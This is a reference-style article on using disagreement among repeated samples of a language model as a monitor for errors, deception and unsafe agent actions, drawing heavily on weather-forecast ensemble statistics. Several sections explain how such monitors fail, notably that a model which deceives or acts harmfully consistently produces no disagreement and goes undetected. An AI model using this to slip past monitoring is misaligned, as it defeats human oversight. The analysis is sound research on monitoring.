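# Disagreement among sampled reasoning chains as a monitor for misbehavior

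## Sampling a model repeatedly and comparing its answers

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from probabilities it computes as it goes. Ten runs on the same question can therefore produce ten different texts, and sometimes several different answers. Since the early 2020s, researchers have treated disagreement among the runs as a warning sign and put more trust in an answer when the runs agree.

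Disagreement among repeated runs can be used in a monitor, a procedure that scores a model's output while the model is working. When the score crosses a threshold, the monitor triggers a response, such as withholding the answer or sending the case to a person. Many monitors need something that is hard to get, such as labeled examples of the fault or access to the model's internals. Counting how often repeated runs disagree needs neither, but it takes more computing time because each extra run repeats the whole task.

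### How one input gives different texts

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the input and everything written so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and one unusual draw near the beginning can change the rest of the text. Many current models write out a long reasoning chain before they answer or act. A sample is one complete run, including the chain and the final answer or action.

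A setting called temperature, written T, controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For two possible tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, T = 0.5 changes them to about 0.84 and 0.16, and T = 2 changes them to about 0.60 and 0.40. At T = 0, the software always picks the most likely token. At other temperatures, it draws tokens using a random number generator, which starts from a number called the random seed. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten samples per question at temperature 1, changing only the seed between samples.

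A temperature of 0 should remove all variation, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that 1,000 runs of the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 on the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The variation arose because the number of requests the server handles together changes the order in which it adds numbers. Rounding then makes the sums differ slightly, which can change the choice between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. When the engineers kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

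Users of commercial models have lost some control over this process. Since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic has rejected any temperature other than the default, and it leaves the text of the reasoning out of the response unless the user asks for a summary. Users must still omit the temperature setting on the company's newest models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. A user of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reported a similar restriction in the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, quoting an error message that rejected every value but the default of 1. Users can still run such a model ten times and compare its answers, but they cannot raise the temperature to see whether an answer stays the same. Mainly the models' developers and people who work with open models can compare full reasoning chains.

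### Answers, reasoning and actions

Samples can differ in their final answers, their reasoning, or the actions the model takes, and they can differ in one of these without differing in the others. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a school math problem about a woman who eats some of her eggs, bakes with others and sells the rest. One chain does the subtraction in a single line and another does it in two steps, but both arrive at 18 dollars. The paper builds on this with self-consistency decoding, which samples many chains and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. Wang and colleagues introduced the method to make models more accurate, and it raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of grade-school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

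The method relies on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do. Any disagreement monitor needs this hypothesis too. It applies only to answers and doesn't imply that a difference in reasoning alone is a sign of trouble. A monitor that compares the reasoning itself therefore has to distinguish real conflicts, such as two chains that assume opposite facts, from differences in order or wording. Farquhar and colleagues met a version of this problem when they checked biographies written by GPT-4. If they had the model write a sentence again, it might describe the person's family one time and profession the next, without any factual conflict. So they broke each biography into single claims, turned the claims into questions and sampled answers to those.

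Repeated runs of an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task through tools such as a command line, are difficult to compare because each step changes the situation for the next. Once two runs have diverged, their actions may differ simply because each is the right response to its own situation. The cleanest comparison samples the next action several times from the same point in the task.

### Measuring disagreement

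The simplest measure is agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer. Researchers also call it self-consistency, after the decoding method. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, write it for K samples as

agreement = (1/K) × (number of samples whose answer equals the majority answer).

If an agent is asked to free disk space and its next action is sampled ten times, it might delete temporary files in seven samples and the backups in three. Agreement, the share of samples that chose the most common action, is then 7/10 = 0.7, and disagreement is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. This score flags the case but doesn't show which action is bad, because it would also be 0.3 if seven samples had deleted the backups and three the temporary files.

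Entropy uses the whole distribution of answers instead of the top one alone. If p(a) is the share of samples that give answer a, then

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

with the sum running over all the different answers. For the 7 to 3 split this gives −(0.7 × ln 0.7) − (0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.250 + 0.361 = 0.611. (With logarithms to base 2 the same split has an entropy of 0.881 bits.) Entropy is zero when all samples agree and reaches its maximum, ln K, when every sample gives a different answer. The two measures can rank cases differently, as some possible splits of ten samples show:

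| Split of ten samples | Agreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| 7–3 | 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 7–1–1–1 | 0.7 | 0.940 |
| 5–5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| ten different answers | 0.1 | 2.303 |

A 7–1–1–1 split has both more agreement and more entropy than a 5–5 split. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, prefer entropy because it is sensitive to the minority answers. But both measures are coarse when there are few samples. Arana and colleagues drew five samples per question, which can split in only seven ways.

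Both measures require deciding when two answers are the same. This is easy for a number or a multiple-choice letter, apart from details such as treating 26 and 26.00 as equal. For free text it is the main problem, and *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy to address it. The paper's example is the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94, just as high as if the second answer had been "Rome". Merging the two answers that mean Paris gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

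Kuhn and colleagues automate the merging with a second, smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question. The model's judgments matched human labels in 92.7% of cases on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues, whose *Nature* paper popularized the method, added a version for models whose token probabilities are unavailable. It computes entropy from the share of samples in each group.

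The grouping step can produce false alarms. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, although the samples did not contradict one another. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and this is at least as hard for actions, because the similarity of two commands does not reliably show whether they delete the same files.

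### Honest error, deception and unsafe action

A monitor can be used to predict honest errors, deception, or unsafe actions. An honest error is a wrong answer from a model that has no better one to give. Deception is a misleading output from a model whose own information supports a different one. An unsafe action is harmful whether or not the model says anything false, as when an agent accurately announces that it will delete the backups and then deletes them. This reference uses "misbehavior" to mean deception and unsafe answers or actions.

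The case for using disagreement as a signal is most direct for honest errors caused by missing knowledge. If nothing in the model determines the answer, the answer depends on chance and varies from run to run. Farquhar and colleagues call such answers confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. In one of their examples, a model was asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

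They distinguish confabulations from other faults that look the same to a reader: misconceptions learned from bad training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and "lies" in pursuit of a reward. They write that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". This limit matters for safety because a deceptive model can be consistent. If training has rewarded a particular falsehood, the model may produce it in every sample. Disagreement would show up only if the model deceives in some runs and is truthful in others, or if it makes up new details each time. An agent may also choose a harmful action as consistently as a harmless one. The method's success at catching confabulations is therefore weak evidence that it would catch misbehavior, which needs separate experiments.

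### Discrimination and calibration

Such experiments usually report discrimination, which is how well a score ranks bad cases above good ones. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, which means that the wrong answer has the higher score in about 79 of 100 random pairs of one wrong and one right answer.

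A score is calibrated if it can serve as a probability, so that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Agreement is a count of votes, so its possible values depend on the number of samples, and an answer with 90% of the votes doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being right. Del and colleagues therefore evaluate agreement by AUROC, which doesn't require calibrated scores.

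Agreement scores can separate right answers from wrong ones well and still be poor estimates of the probability that an answer is right. Suppose a model answers ten questions, with ten samples for each. It gets five right, all with agreement 1.0, and five wrong, four with agreement 0.9 and one with 1.0. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher agreement in 20 of them and ties in 5. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 22.5/25 = 0.90, which is very good. But the scores average 0.96 when only half the answers are right, and all four answers with a score of 0.9 are wrong.

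Someone who knows the true answers to a set of similar questions can recalibrate the scores, for example by reading 0.9 as "almost certainly wrong". Recalibration cannot separate the wrong answer to the last question from the right answers, because the model repeated that wrong answer ten times and it got the same score as they did.

### The precedent of weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have used the same idea for much longer. They never know the present state of the atmosphere exactly, because instruments are imperfect and leave large gaps, and small errors in the starting state can grow into large ones within days. Forecasters can't tell from a single forecast whether this is happening, so they run the computer model many times from slightly different starting states, sometimes with different versions of the model. They call the resulting set of forecasts an ensemble.

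They hoped that the ensemble would also show how much to trust the forecast. If the members stay close together, small errors are not growing much that day, and the real weather should stay close to them too. If the members diverge, the real weather may end up far from their average. *Ensemble spread*, an entry in the American Meteorological Society's glossary, defines spread as the average difference between the individual forecasts and their mean, and describes it as commonly used to predict the size of the forecast error. Researchers often compute it as the standard deviation of the members around the mean.

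Wang and colleagues describe their method as a kind of "self-ensemble". The comparison with weather forecasting is useful but limited. Forecasters choose variations in the starting state to represent what they do not know about the atmosphere, whereas repeated samples from a language model use the same input and the same model and differ only in their random draws. The spread of the answers reflects the probabilities the model learned in training, which nobody designed to match the model's ignorance, let alone its honesty. Kuhn and colleagues expected sampling from several independently trained models to work better, but training them is often too expensive.

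### What "reliable" would require

The claim under test is that the more a model's samples disagree, the more likely the model is to be wrong, deceiving or about to act unsafely, and that this link is strong enough to act on. For a monitor to be reliable in this sense, enough of the cases it flags must be bad to justify the delay or human attention that each alarm requires. A monitor fails this requirement if harmless variety sets it off, as when a question has several good answers.

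Among the cases the monitor doesn't flag, bad ones must also be rare enough for people to go ahead without checking. In the invented example above, a rule that flags any disagreement raises four alarms, all correct, but one of the six answers it passes is wrong. Whether such a miss is tolerable depends on the target. One wrong answer in six may be acceptable in a trivia game, but an operator who lets an agent delete files whenever ten samples agree is relying entirely on the monitor to catch bad deletions.

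## When spread should predict error: the statistical theory

Ensemble spread predicts the size of the forecast error if the real weather behaves like one more member of the ensemble. Statisticians then call the truth and the members exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them would leave their joint probabilities unchanged. If they are exchangeable, someone given eleven unlabeled temperatures for each of many days, ten from the ensemble and one from a thermometer, can only guess which one came from the thermometer.

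### What follows from exchangeability

Suppose that, given what forecasters know today, tomorrow's temperature is a random draw from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that each of the M members is an independent draw from the same distribution. The forecast is the mean of the members. It misses for two reasons. The true temperature lies some distance from μ, which contributes σ² to the expected squared error. The ensemble mean also lies some distance from μ, because it averages only M draws, and this contributes σ²/M. Together they give

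expected squared error = σ² + σ²/M = (1 + 1/M) σ².

Forecasters don't know σ², but they can estimate it with the ensemble variance, which is the sum of the members' squared deviations from their mean, divided by M − 1. On average this estimate equals σ², so the expected squared error is (1 + 1/M) times the expected ensemble variance. For ten members with a spread of 2.0 degrees, the variance is 4.0 and the expected squared error is 1.1 × 4.0 = 4.4, so the root-mean-square error should be about 2.1 degrees. With two members and the same spread, it would be about 2.4 degrees.

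The result does not require independence, which only makes the derivation shorter. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) gives the same relation whenever the truth and the members are exchangeable over a collection of forecasts. For means, variances and covariances, exchangeability requires that the members have the same long-run mean and variance as the truth, and that two members have the same covariance as a member and the truth.

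They also prove that the converse fails, because spread can match error in an ensemble that is not exchangeable with the truth. Suppose the true temperature has a variance of 10 over many days and each member has a variance of 12, with equal means. Suppose also that the covariance is 9 between two members and 8 between a member and the truth. In a very large ensemble, the average ensemble variance is 12 − 9 = 3, and the average squared error of the ensemble mean is 9 + 10 − (2 × 8) = 3. Spread and error match even though the members vary more from day to day than the true temperature does and are more closely correlated with one another than with the truth.

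A mismatch between spread and error is more informative. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) tests a machine-learning weather model by dividing the ensemble's spread, corrected for ensemble size, by the error of its mean. A perfect ensemble should have a ratio of about 1. A lower ratio suggests that the ensemble is underdispersed, meaning that its spread is too small for its errors. Bias can also lower the ratio, because an error common to all members adds to the error of their mean but not to their spread.

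Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, show this with ten neural networks that forecast river flow in western Canada. The networks have the same design and training data, and differ only in their random starting values and the order in which they received the data. The error of network m can be written as

error of network m = b + δₘ,

where b is the bias common to all ten networks and δₘ is the part that varies with the random seed. Subtracting one network's forecast from another's removes b, so no comparison among the networks can reveal it. If the ten temperature forecasts above had a common bias of 3 degrees, the expected squared error would rise from 4.4 to 13.4 and the root-mean-square error from 2.1 to about 3.7 degrees, while the spread stayed at 2.0. In the river forecasts, the error was about twice the corrected spread at ordinary flows and up to four times at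 the highest, though errors in measuring the flow account for some of the gap.

### Why a perfect ensemble still predicts single errors poorly

Even without bias, spread predicts error only on average. If errors follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation equals the spread, the error on a day with a spread of 4 degrees is typically twice as large as on a day with a spread of 2. But in about 30% of such pairs, the day with the smaller spread has the larger error, because small errors are common even when the spread is large. The spread describes the distribution of possible errors, and the forecaster sees only one draw from it.

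Researchers often summarize the link by the correlation between spread and absolute error across many days. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, use a simple model from Houtekamer (1993) to find the maximum possible value of this correlation. In the model, the logarithm of the spread s varies from day to day with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is b (not the bias above). The error is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, so it can be written as s × z, where z is a standard normal variable independent of s.

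The average of |z| is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The covariance of s with the absolute error s|z| is therefore √(2/π) times the variance of s. The variance of the absolute error is the mean of s² minus 2/π times the square of the mean of s. For this distribution of spread, the squared mean of s divided by the mean of s² equals exp(−b²). Putting these together gives the squared correlation:

r² = (2/π)(1 − exp(−b²)) / (1 − (2/π) exp(−b²)).

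| b | Spread one standard deviation above the median | Correlation r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times the median | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times the median | 0.53 |
| 1 | 2.7 times the median | 0.72 |
| No limit | No limit | Approaches 0.80 |

If the spread were the same every day, it could not distinguish one day from another, and the correlation would be zero. More variation in spread raises the correlation, but the randomness in z keeps it below √(2/π). Grimit and Mass put b at 0.3 to 0.5 for real forecast ensembles, which gives a maximum correlation of 0.36 to 0.53 under the formula. A measured correlation of 0.4 may therefore be close to the best possible, even though it looks weak.

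The ceiling also depends on the choice of measures. Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, calculate that the correlation between ensemble variance and squared error cannot exceed √(1/3), about 0.58. Any measured correlation has to be compared with the ceiling for the same measures and the same variation in spread. For the same reason, Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, expect spread to be most useful when it is far above or below its usual value.

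The link between spread and error becomes much clearer when forecasters group cases with similar spread. In *Investigation of the Linear Variance Calibration Using an Idealized Stochastic Ensemble*, Kolczynski, Stauffer and colleagues simulated 100,000 forecasts from perfect ensembles of 20 members, sorted them by ensemble variance and divided them into groups of 1,000. Across the groups, the variance of the errors rose almost linearly with the ensemble variance, but the slope was about 0.7 instead of the expected 1. Twenty draws give only a rough estimate of the true spread, so the group with the lowest measured spread includes cases whose members were close together by luck. The slope approached 1 only with more than 200 members. This problem is worse for monitors that draw five or ten samples from a language model.

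When outcomes are either right or wrong, agreement and entropy are better measures of spread than variance. Grimit and Mass simulated a perfect 50-member ensemble with b = 0.5 and divided the possible outcomes into ten equally likely bins, counting a forecast as a success if the truth fell in the predicted bin. They predicted each forecast's chance of success from how often forecasts with a similar spread had succeeded, and scored these predictions by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Compared with always predicting the overall success rate, agreement improved the score by 10.3%, entropy by 9.5% and variance by 2.5%, so most of the uncertainty about single cases remained even with a perfect ensemble and a suitable measure.

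### Disagreement about good and bad behavior

Now suppose that a language model misbehaves with probability p each time it runs on a certain input, independently of its other runs. Two samples differ if the first is bad and the second good, which has probability p(1 − p), or the other way round, which has the same probability. So

chance that two samples differ = 2p(1 − p).

| p | Two samples differ | Ten samples all good | Ten samples all bad | Ten samples mixed |
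|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 90% | under 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 35% | under 0.1% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | under 0.1% | 35% | 65% |
| 0.95 | 0.095 | under 0.1% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If each sampled chain misbehaves with probability p, disagreement is the same at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, so it cannot show which behavior is bad. Above p = 0.5, disagreement falls as misbehavior becomes more common. At p = 0.95, ten independent samples all misbehave about 60% of the time, and at p = 1 they never disagree.

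Treating the majority behavior as good works only if p, the probability that a single run misbehaves, is below one half. At p = 0.9, the chance that most of ten independent runs misbehave is above 99%, so self-consistency decoding would misbehave more often than a single run.

The split into bias and variance applies here too. Score a bad run as 1 and a good run as 0, and let the intended score be 0. The expected squared error of a run is then p, and it divides into

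p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the squared bias, because the average score lies p above the intended one. The second is the variance, and disagreement between samples depends only on this second term. Variance makes up 90% of the expected error at p = 0.1, 5% at p = 0.95 and none of it at p = 1.

The usefulness of disagreement therefore depends on how p varies across inputs, which the overall rate of misbehavior does not reveal. For example, two models could both misbehave in 3% of all runs. The first misbehaves 30% of the time on a tenth of its inputs and never on the rest. Ten samples on one of its problem inputs will disagree about 97% of the time, so disagreement flags nearly all of those inputs. The second misbehaves every time on 3% of its inputs and never on the rest, so its samples never disagree and all of its misbehavior goes undetected.

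The calculation so far assumes that samples differ only in being good or bad. Without labels, a monitor can only compare answers or actions, and the chance that two of them differ is 1 − Σ p(a)², where p(a) is the probability of answer or action a. An agent that frees disk space by deleting temporary files half the time and compressing old logs half the time has a disagreement of 0.5, though it never misbehaves (p = 0). A model that invents a new false excuse in every run always misbehaves (p = 1), and its samples always disagree. The monitor would catch this model only because its falsehoods vary, and it would treat the harmless agent much the same way.

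### The assumptions behind the comparison with weather

Weather forecasters design their ensembles to represent the possible sources of error. According to *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (Scher and Messori, 2020), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts looks for the small changes to the starting state that will grow fastest. It also randomly alters the rates at which certain variables change during the forecast, to represent uncertainty in the model's approximations of physical processes. Roulston (2005) notes that errors in the model can also contribute significantly to forecast error, and that this led forecasters to combine several models in one ensemble.

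Repeated samples from a language model share one prompt and one set of weights, the trained numbers that determine each token's probability. Gallant and Wilson's river networks differed more, since each had its own weights, yet their spread still could not reveal the error they shared. Repeated samples share any false belief or bad goal that the weights produce in every run, as well as any misleading statement in the prompt.

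Scher and Messori point out that "ensemble" has a broader meaning in machine learning, where it covers any method that trains models several times and averages their predictions, even if the individual models are unrealistic and only the average is useful. Voting over language-model samples can succeed in this sense, by raising accuracy, even if the spread of the samples doesn't measure uncertainty well.

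GenCast is an intermediate case, because it also generates its output step by step from random draws. Price and colleagues trained it on 40 years of reconstructed past weather to produce the next state of the atmosphere from the previous two. Because the real next state was the training target, training pushed the samples and the truth toward being exchangeable. The researchers still varied the starting states, because random draws inside the model do not represent errors in the observations.

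Developers first train a language model to predict text that people wrote. At best, this makes the samples exchangeable with what a person might have written next. If many people share a misconception, the samples can be wrong because they repeat it as often as people do. Later training changes the probabilities, usually to make certain outputs more common, but it doesn't make the right answer exchangeable with the samples either.

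If the right answer were exchangeable with the samples, a sample would match the right answer as often as it matched another sample. Researchers can check this. On a set of questions where two samples match 90% of the time, the model would then be right 90% of the time. A model that repeats one wrong answer fails this test, since its samples always match each other and never match the right answer. Experiments are needed to measure how far real models depart from exchangeability.

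The assumption is harder even to state for intended behavior. Weather can be treated as a draw from a distribution because it could have turned out differently, but an operator who wants an agent to leave the backups alone wants this in every run. The intended behavior is a fixed standard, and a model can miss it by the same amount every time.

### Varying the prompt or the model

Paraphrasing the prompt comes closest to varying the starting state of a weather forecast. Suppose the probability of misbehavior, p, depends on the wording and averages p̄ over the possible wordings. Two samples from wordings chosen independently at random differ in whether they misbehave with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄). For two samples from the same wording, the average probability is lower by twice the variance of p across wordings. If an agent deletes the backups every time under half of the wordings and never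 under the other half, samples from the same wording never differ, but samples from independently chosen wordings differ half the time.

Paraphrasing the prompt can expose behavior that is consistent under one wording but changes under others, though not behavior that stays the same under every wording. It also adds false alarms if a paraphrase accidentally changes the task. For example, the correct actions may differ if an agent is told to delete unnecessary files instead of to free disk space.

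Using several models also varies the weights. If one model misbehaves with probability p and another with probability q, their samples differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). When p = 1 and q = 0, this equals 1, so every comparison between the two models reveals a fault that samples from the first model alone would not show. A fault that both models share stays hidden, and how often this happens depends on how correlated the models' errors are.

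But a difference between two models may come from the weaker one's mistakes and have nothing to do with the monitored model. The difference also doesn't show which model is at fault, so a person or another check has to decide. A weather ensemble of several models has the same limitation until the weather is observed.

### Counting differences and counting bad runs

All these monitors measure disagreement by comparing samples with one another, without judging whether any of them is bad. Another procedure also runs the model many times, but then a judge (a person, a program or another model) labels each run as good or bad. The share of bad runs estimates p directly. If all ten runs are bad, disagreement is zero but the judged rate of bad runs is 100%.

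A judged rate can therefore tell p = 0.1 from p = 0.9 and can detect misbehavior that occurs every time, but it is imprecise with few runs. With a true p of 0.1, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/K) is about 0.09 for K = 10 runs and 0.03 for K = 100. If the judge finds no bad runs among ten, p could be as high as 0.26 at 95% confidence. With no bad runs among a hundred, that bound falls to about 0.03.

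Unlike measuring disagreement, the procedure also requires a judge that can recognize misbehavior. When misbehavior is rare, the judge's wrong flags can outnumber its correct ones. Suppose 1% of runs are bad, and the judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. It will flag 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9% of all runs, which is nearly three times the true rate. More than two thirds of the flagged runs will be good.

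Experiments that use repeated sampling can therefore answer different questions. If researchers run a model 100 times on one prompt and a judge finds that it lied in 30 runs, they have estimated p for that prompt. To test disagreement as a monitor, they would have to score the disagreement on many inputs without using labels, then use the judge's labels to calculate the AUROC of those scores.

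## What weather forecasters found when they tested spread against error

Weather forecasters can compare spread with error every day, because they know the ensemble's spread when they issue a forecast and can measure the error a few days later. They have done this since the 1980s for many variables, regions and lead times (how far in advance a forecast is made). For single forecasts, the correlation between spread and error is usually about 0.3 to 0.6.

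### Correlations for single forecasts

Kalnay and Dalcher (1987) ran one of the early tests, using forecasts that started from five estimates of the state of the atmosphere, which differed because they drew on different observing systems. Disagreement among the five forecasts predicted their quality rather poorly for the Northern Hemisphere as a whole, but very well within single regions. On any given day, forecasts are usually excellent in some parts of a hemisphere and poor in others, and a single score averages them out. The test covered only one month, so the regional result was promising but not conclusive.

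Grimit and Mass later reviewed fourteen studies, on subjects ranging from tropical cyclone tracks to thunderstorm rainfall. These included Barker's 1991 study, which assumed a perfect model, and Buizza's 1997 study of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ensemble. The data were usually widely scattered, and the correlations between spread and error generally did not exceed 0.6 to 0.7.

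*Initial Results of a Mesoscale Short-Range Ensemble Forecasting System* (Grimit and Mass, 2002) reports one of the higher correlations, from the reviewers' own region, the US Pacific Northwest. Grimit and Mass ran one regional model from five different starting states. Across 102 days in the first half of 2000, the correlation between spread and error in wind direction near the ground was about 0.6. They contrast this with two other American ensembles, whose correlations were generally below 0.4. One of those two was larger and more varied than theirs. *Objective Verification of the SAMEX '98 Ensemble Forecasts* reports that it had 25 members from several forecast systems, though the full set was available on only 8 days.

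Roulston (2005), in *A comparison of predictors of the error of weather forecasts*, tested a European forecasting center's ensemble over North America for most of 2004. The ensemble had 50 members plus a control forecast, which started from the best estimate of the atmosphere's state. Roulston compared the ensemble's spread with the control forecast's error for temperature near the ground and for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard measure of large-scale flow. Hopson and colleagues tested the same center's rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra River basin in South Asia.

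| Study | Variable | Lead time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimit and Mass | Wind direction | Up to 2 days | About 0.6 |
| Roulston | 500 hPa height | 4, 7 and 10 days | 0.43, 0.40, 0.40 |
| Roulston | Temperature | 4, 7 and 10 days | 0.38, 0.42, 0.44 |
| Hopson and colleagues | Rainfall | 1 to 10 days | 0.33 to 0.41 |

Even a perfect ensemble would have a correlation below 1 between spread and error. To find the highest correlation possible for their own data, Hopson and colleagues replaced the observed rainfall with a randomly chosen ensemble member, which makes the ensemble perfect by construction. The correlation rose to between 0.49 and 0.68, depending on the lead time. The real ensemble's correlation was therefore below the maximum, but by less than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

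The wind forecasts are harder to judge. Under the formula in the previous section, a perfect ensemble reaches a correlation of 0.6 only if b, the day-to-day variation in spread, is about 0.6, which is above the usual range. The spread in wind direction may have varied more than usual, but the formula is only approximate for angles.

### When spread is most informative

Whitaker and Loughe expected spread to be most useful where it varies most from day to day. In the US ensemble's forecasts, the link between spread and error was indeed stronger in places where spread varied more. NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* adds that two winters of data were too few to explain why spread varies, so the researchers ran a simplified atmospheric model for 21 winters. The spread of its three-day forecasts varied most over the eastern Pacific and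 eastern Atlantic, where slow changes in the large-scale circulation alter the jet streams. NOAA's map shades the areas where b, the measure of this variation, exceeds 0.28, a level at which even a perfect ensemble could reach a correlation of only 0.34 between spread and error.

Extreme spread is also more informative than average spread. In the wind forecasts, the correlation rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8 when Grimit and Mass kept only the cases with high or low spread. Part of this rise occurs because leaving out the middle cases makes spread vary more, which by itself increases the correlation. But extreme spread was also more informative in their simulation of a perfect 50-member ensemble, where they left out no cases. They used each ensemble to predict the probabilities of errors of different sizes. Compared with assuming the historical distribution of errors every time, this improved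 the score by 6% overall, and most when spread was very high or very low. When spread is near its average, the expected errors are close to the historical ones.

In real forecasts, as in simulations, the relationship between spread and error is much more regular when errors are averaged over forecasts with similar spread. Roulston sorted the forecasts by spread and averaged the errors in blocks of 1,000. The average error rose almost linearly with spread, even though spread explained less than a fifth of the variation among individual errors.

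Spread should also be compared with predictors that need less computation. Roulston tried the average error at the same place over the previous 30 forecasts, which needs only one forecast a day. For four-day temperature forecasts, this average explained 13.1% of the variance in the size of the error, almost as much as the 14.7% for spread. Much of its success came from identifying places where temperature is hard to forecast. When Roulston analyzed each place separately, so that only changes over time counted, recent error explained 6.2% and spread 10.8%. Spread therefore contained information about the particular day that recent error did not.

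The spread of the rainfall forecasts did less well in a similar comparison. Forecasts of heavy rain tend to have larger errors than forecasts of light rain, so Hopson and colleagues built a statistical model that predicted the error from the forecast amount alone. The model outperformed the ensemble's spread on their main score, which measures the correlation relative to that of a perfect ensemble. When they compared averages over groups of similar spread, the model was slightly better than the spread at short lead times and slightly worse at long ones.

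Hopson (2014), in *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship*, recommends asking separately whether spread varies enough to justify running an ensemble and whether the expected error varies with the spread. An ensemble can do well on one of these and badly on the other. In temperature forecasts for the western United States and flow forecasts for the Brahmaputra, Hopson found that statistical correction could make the link between spread and error as reliable as in a perfect ensemble, but lost some of the information that varying spread might have carried.

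### Doubts about the value of spread

Stephen Jewson, who studied temperature forecasts in the early 2000s, doubted that varying spread was worth using at all. His standard of comparison was a linear regression that takes the ensemble mean as the forecast and attaches the same uncertainty to it every day, estimated from past errors. His alternative, spread regression, lets the uncertainty vary:

standard deviation of the forecast = γ + δ × spread,

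where past forecasts determine the constants γ and δ.

In *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration*, spread regression was the only spread-based method that compared favorably with the constant uncertainty. Simply multiplying the spread by a correction factor gave worse forecasts than ignoring the spread. A later summary, *Probabilistic temperature forecasting*, reports that spread regression did slightly better than the constant uncertainty, but the difference was too small to be significant on data not used to fit the constants. The ensemble mean was "dramatically more useful" than the spread.

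Jewson (2004), in *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature*, explains that spread can be related to error and still be useless. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is usually between 1.8 and 2.2 degrees, and the ensemble predicts it perfectly. A forecaster who always assumes 2 degrees will do almost as well, because the standard deviation varies little relative to its average. Jewson writes that the correlation may be large in such a case, but if the errors are normally distributed, a variation of about 10% limits the correlation between spread and absolute error to about 0.13. Still, a correlation can be statistically significant, and as high as a perfect ensemble would allow, yet have no practical use. In a year of European forecasts for London's Heathrow airport, the uncertainty varied little compared with the expected temperature.

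These results cover one variable at a narrow set of locations, and the forecasts are more than twenty years old. Jewson also scored the whole distribution of possible temperatures, and notes that spread might be more useful to someone interested mainly in the extremes. An alarm is closer to that use, because it only has to pick out the highest-risk cases.

Kleeman (2008), in *Limits, Variability, and General Behavior of Statistical Predictability of the Midlatitude Atmosphere*, raises a different doubt. Kleeman measures predictability by relative entropy, which compares the distribution of the ensemble with the long-run distribution of the weather. If both are normal and there is only one variable, it equals

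D = ½ [ln(σ_c²/σ_f²) + σ_f²/σ_c² − 1] + (μ_f − μ_c)²/(2σ_c²),

where μ_f and σ_f are the mean and standard deviation of the forecast, and μ_c and σ_c are those of the long-run weather. The part in square brackets depends only on spread. The last term depends on the signal, the distance of the ensemble mean from normal conditions.

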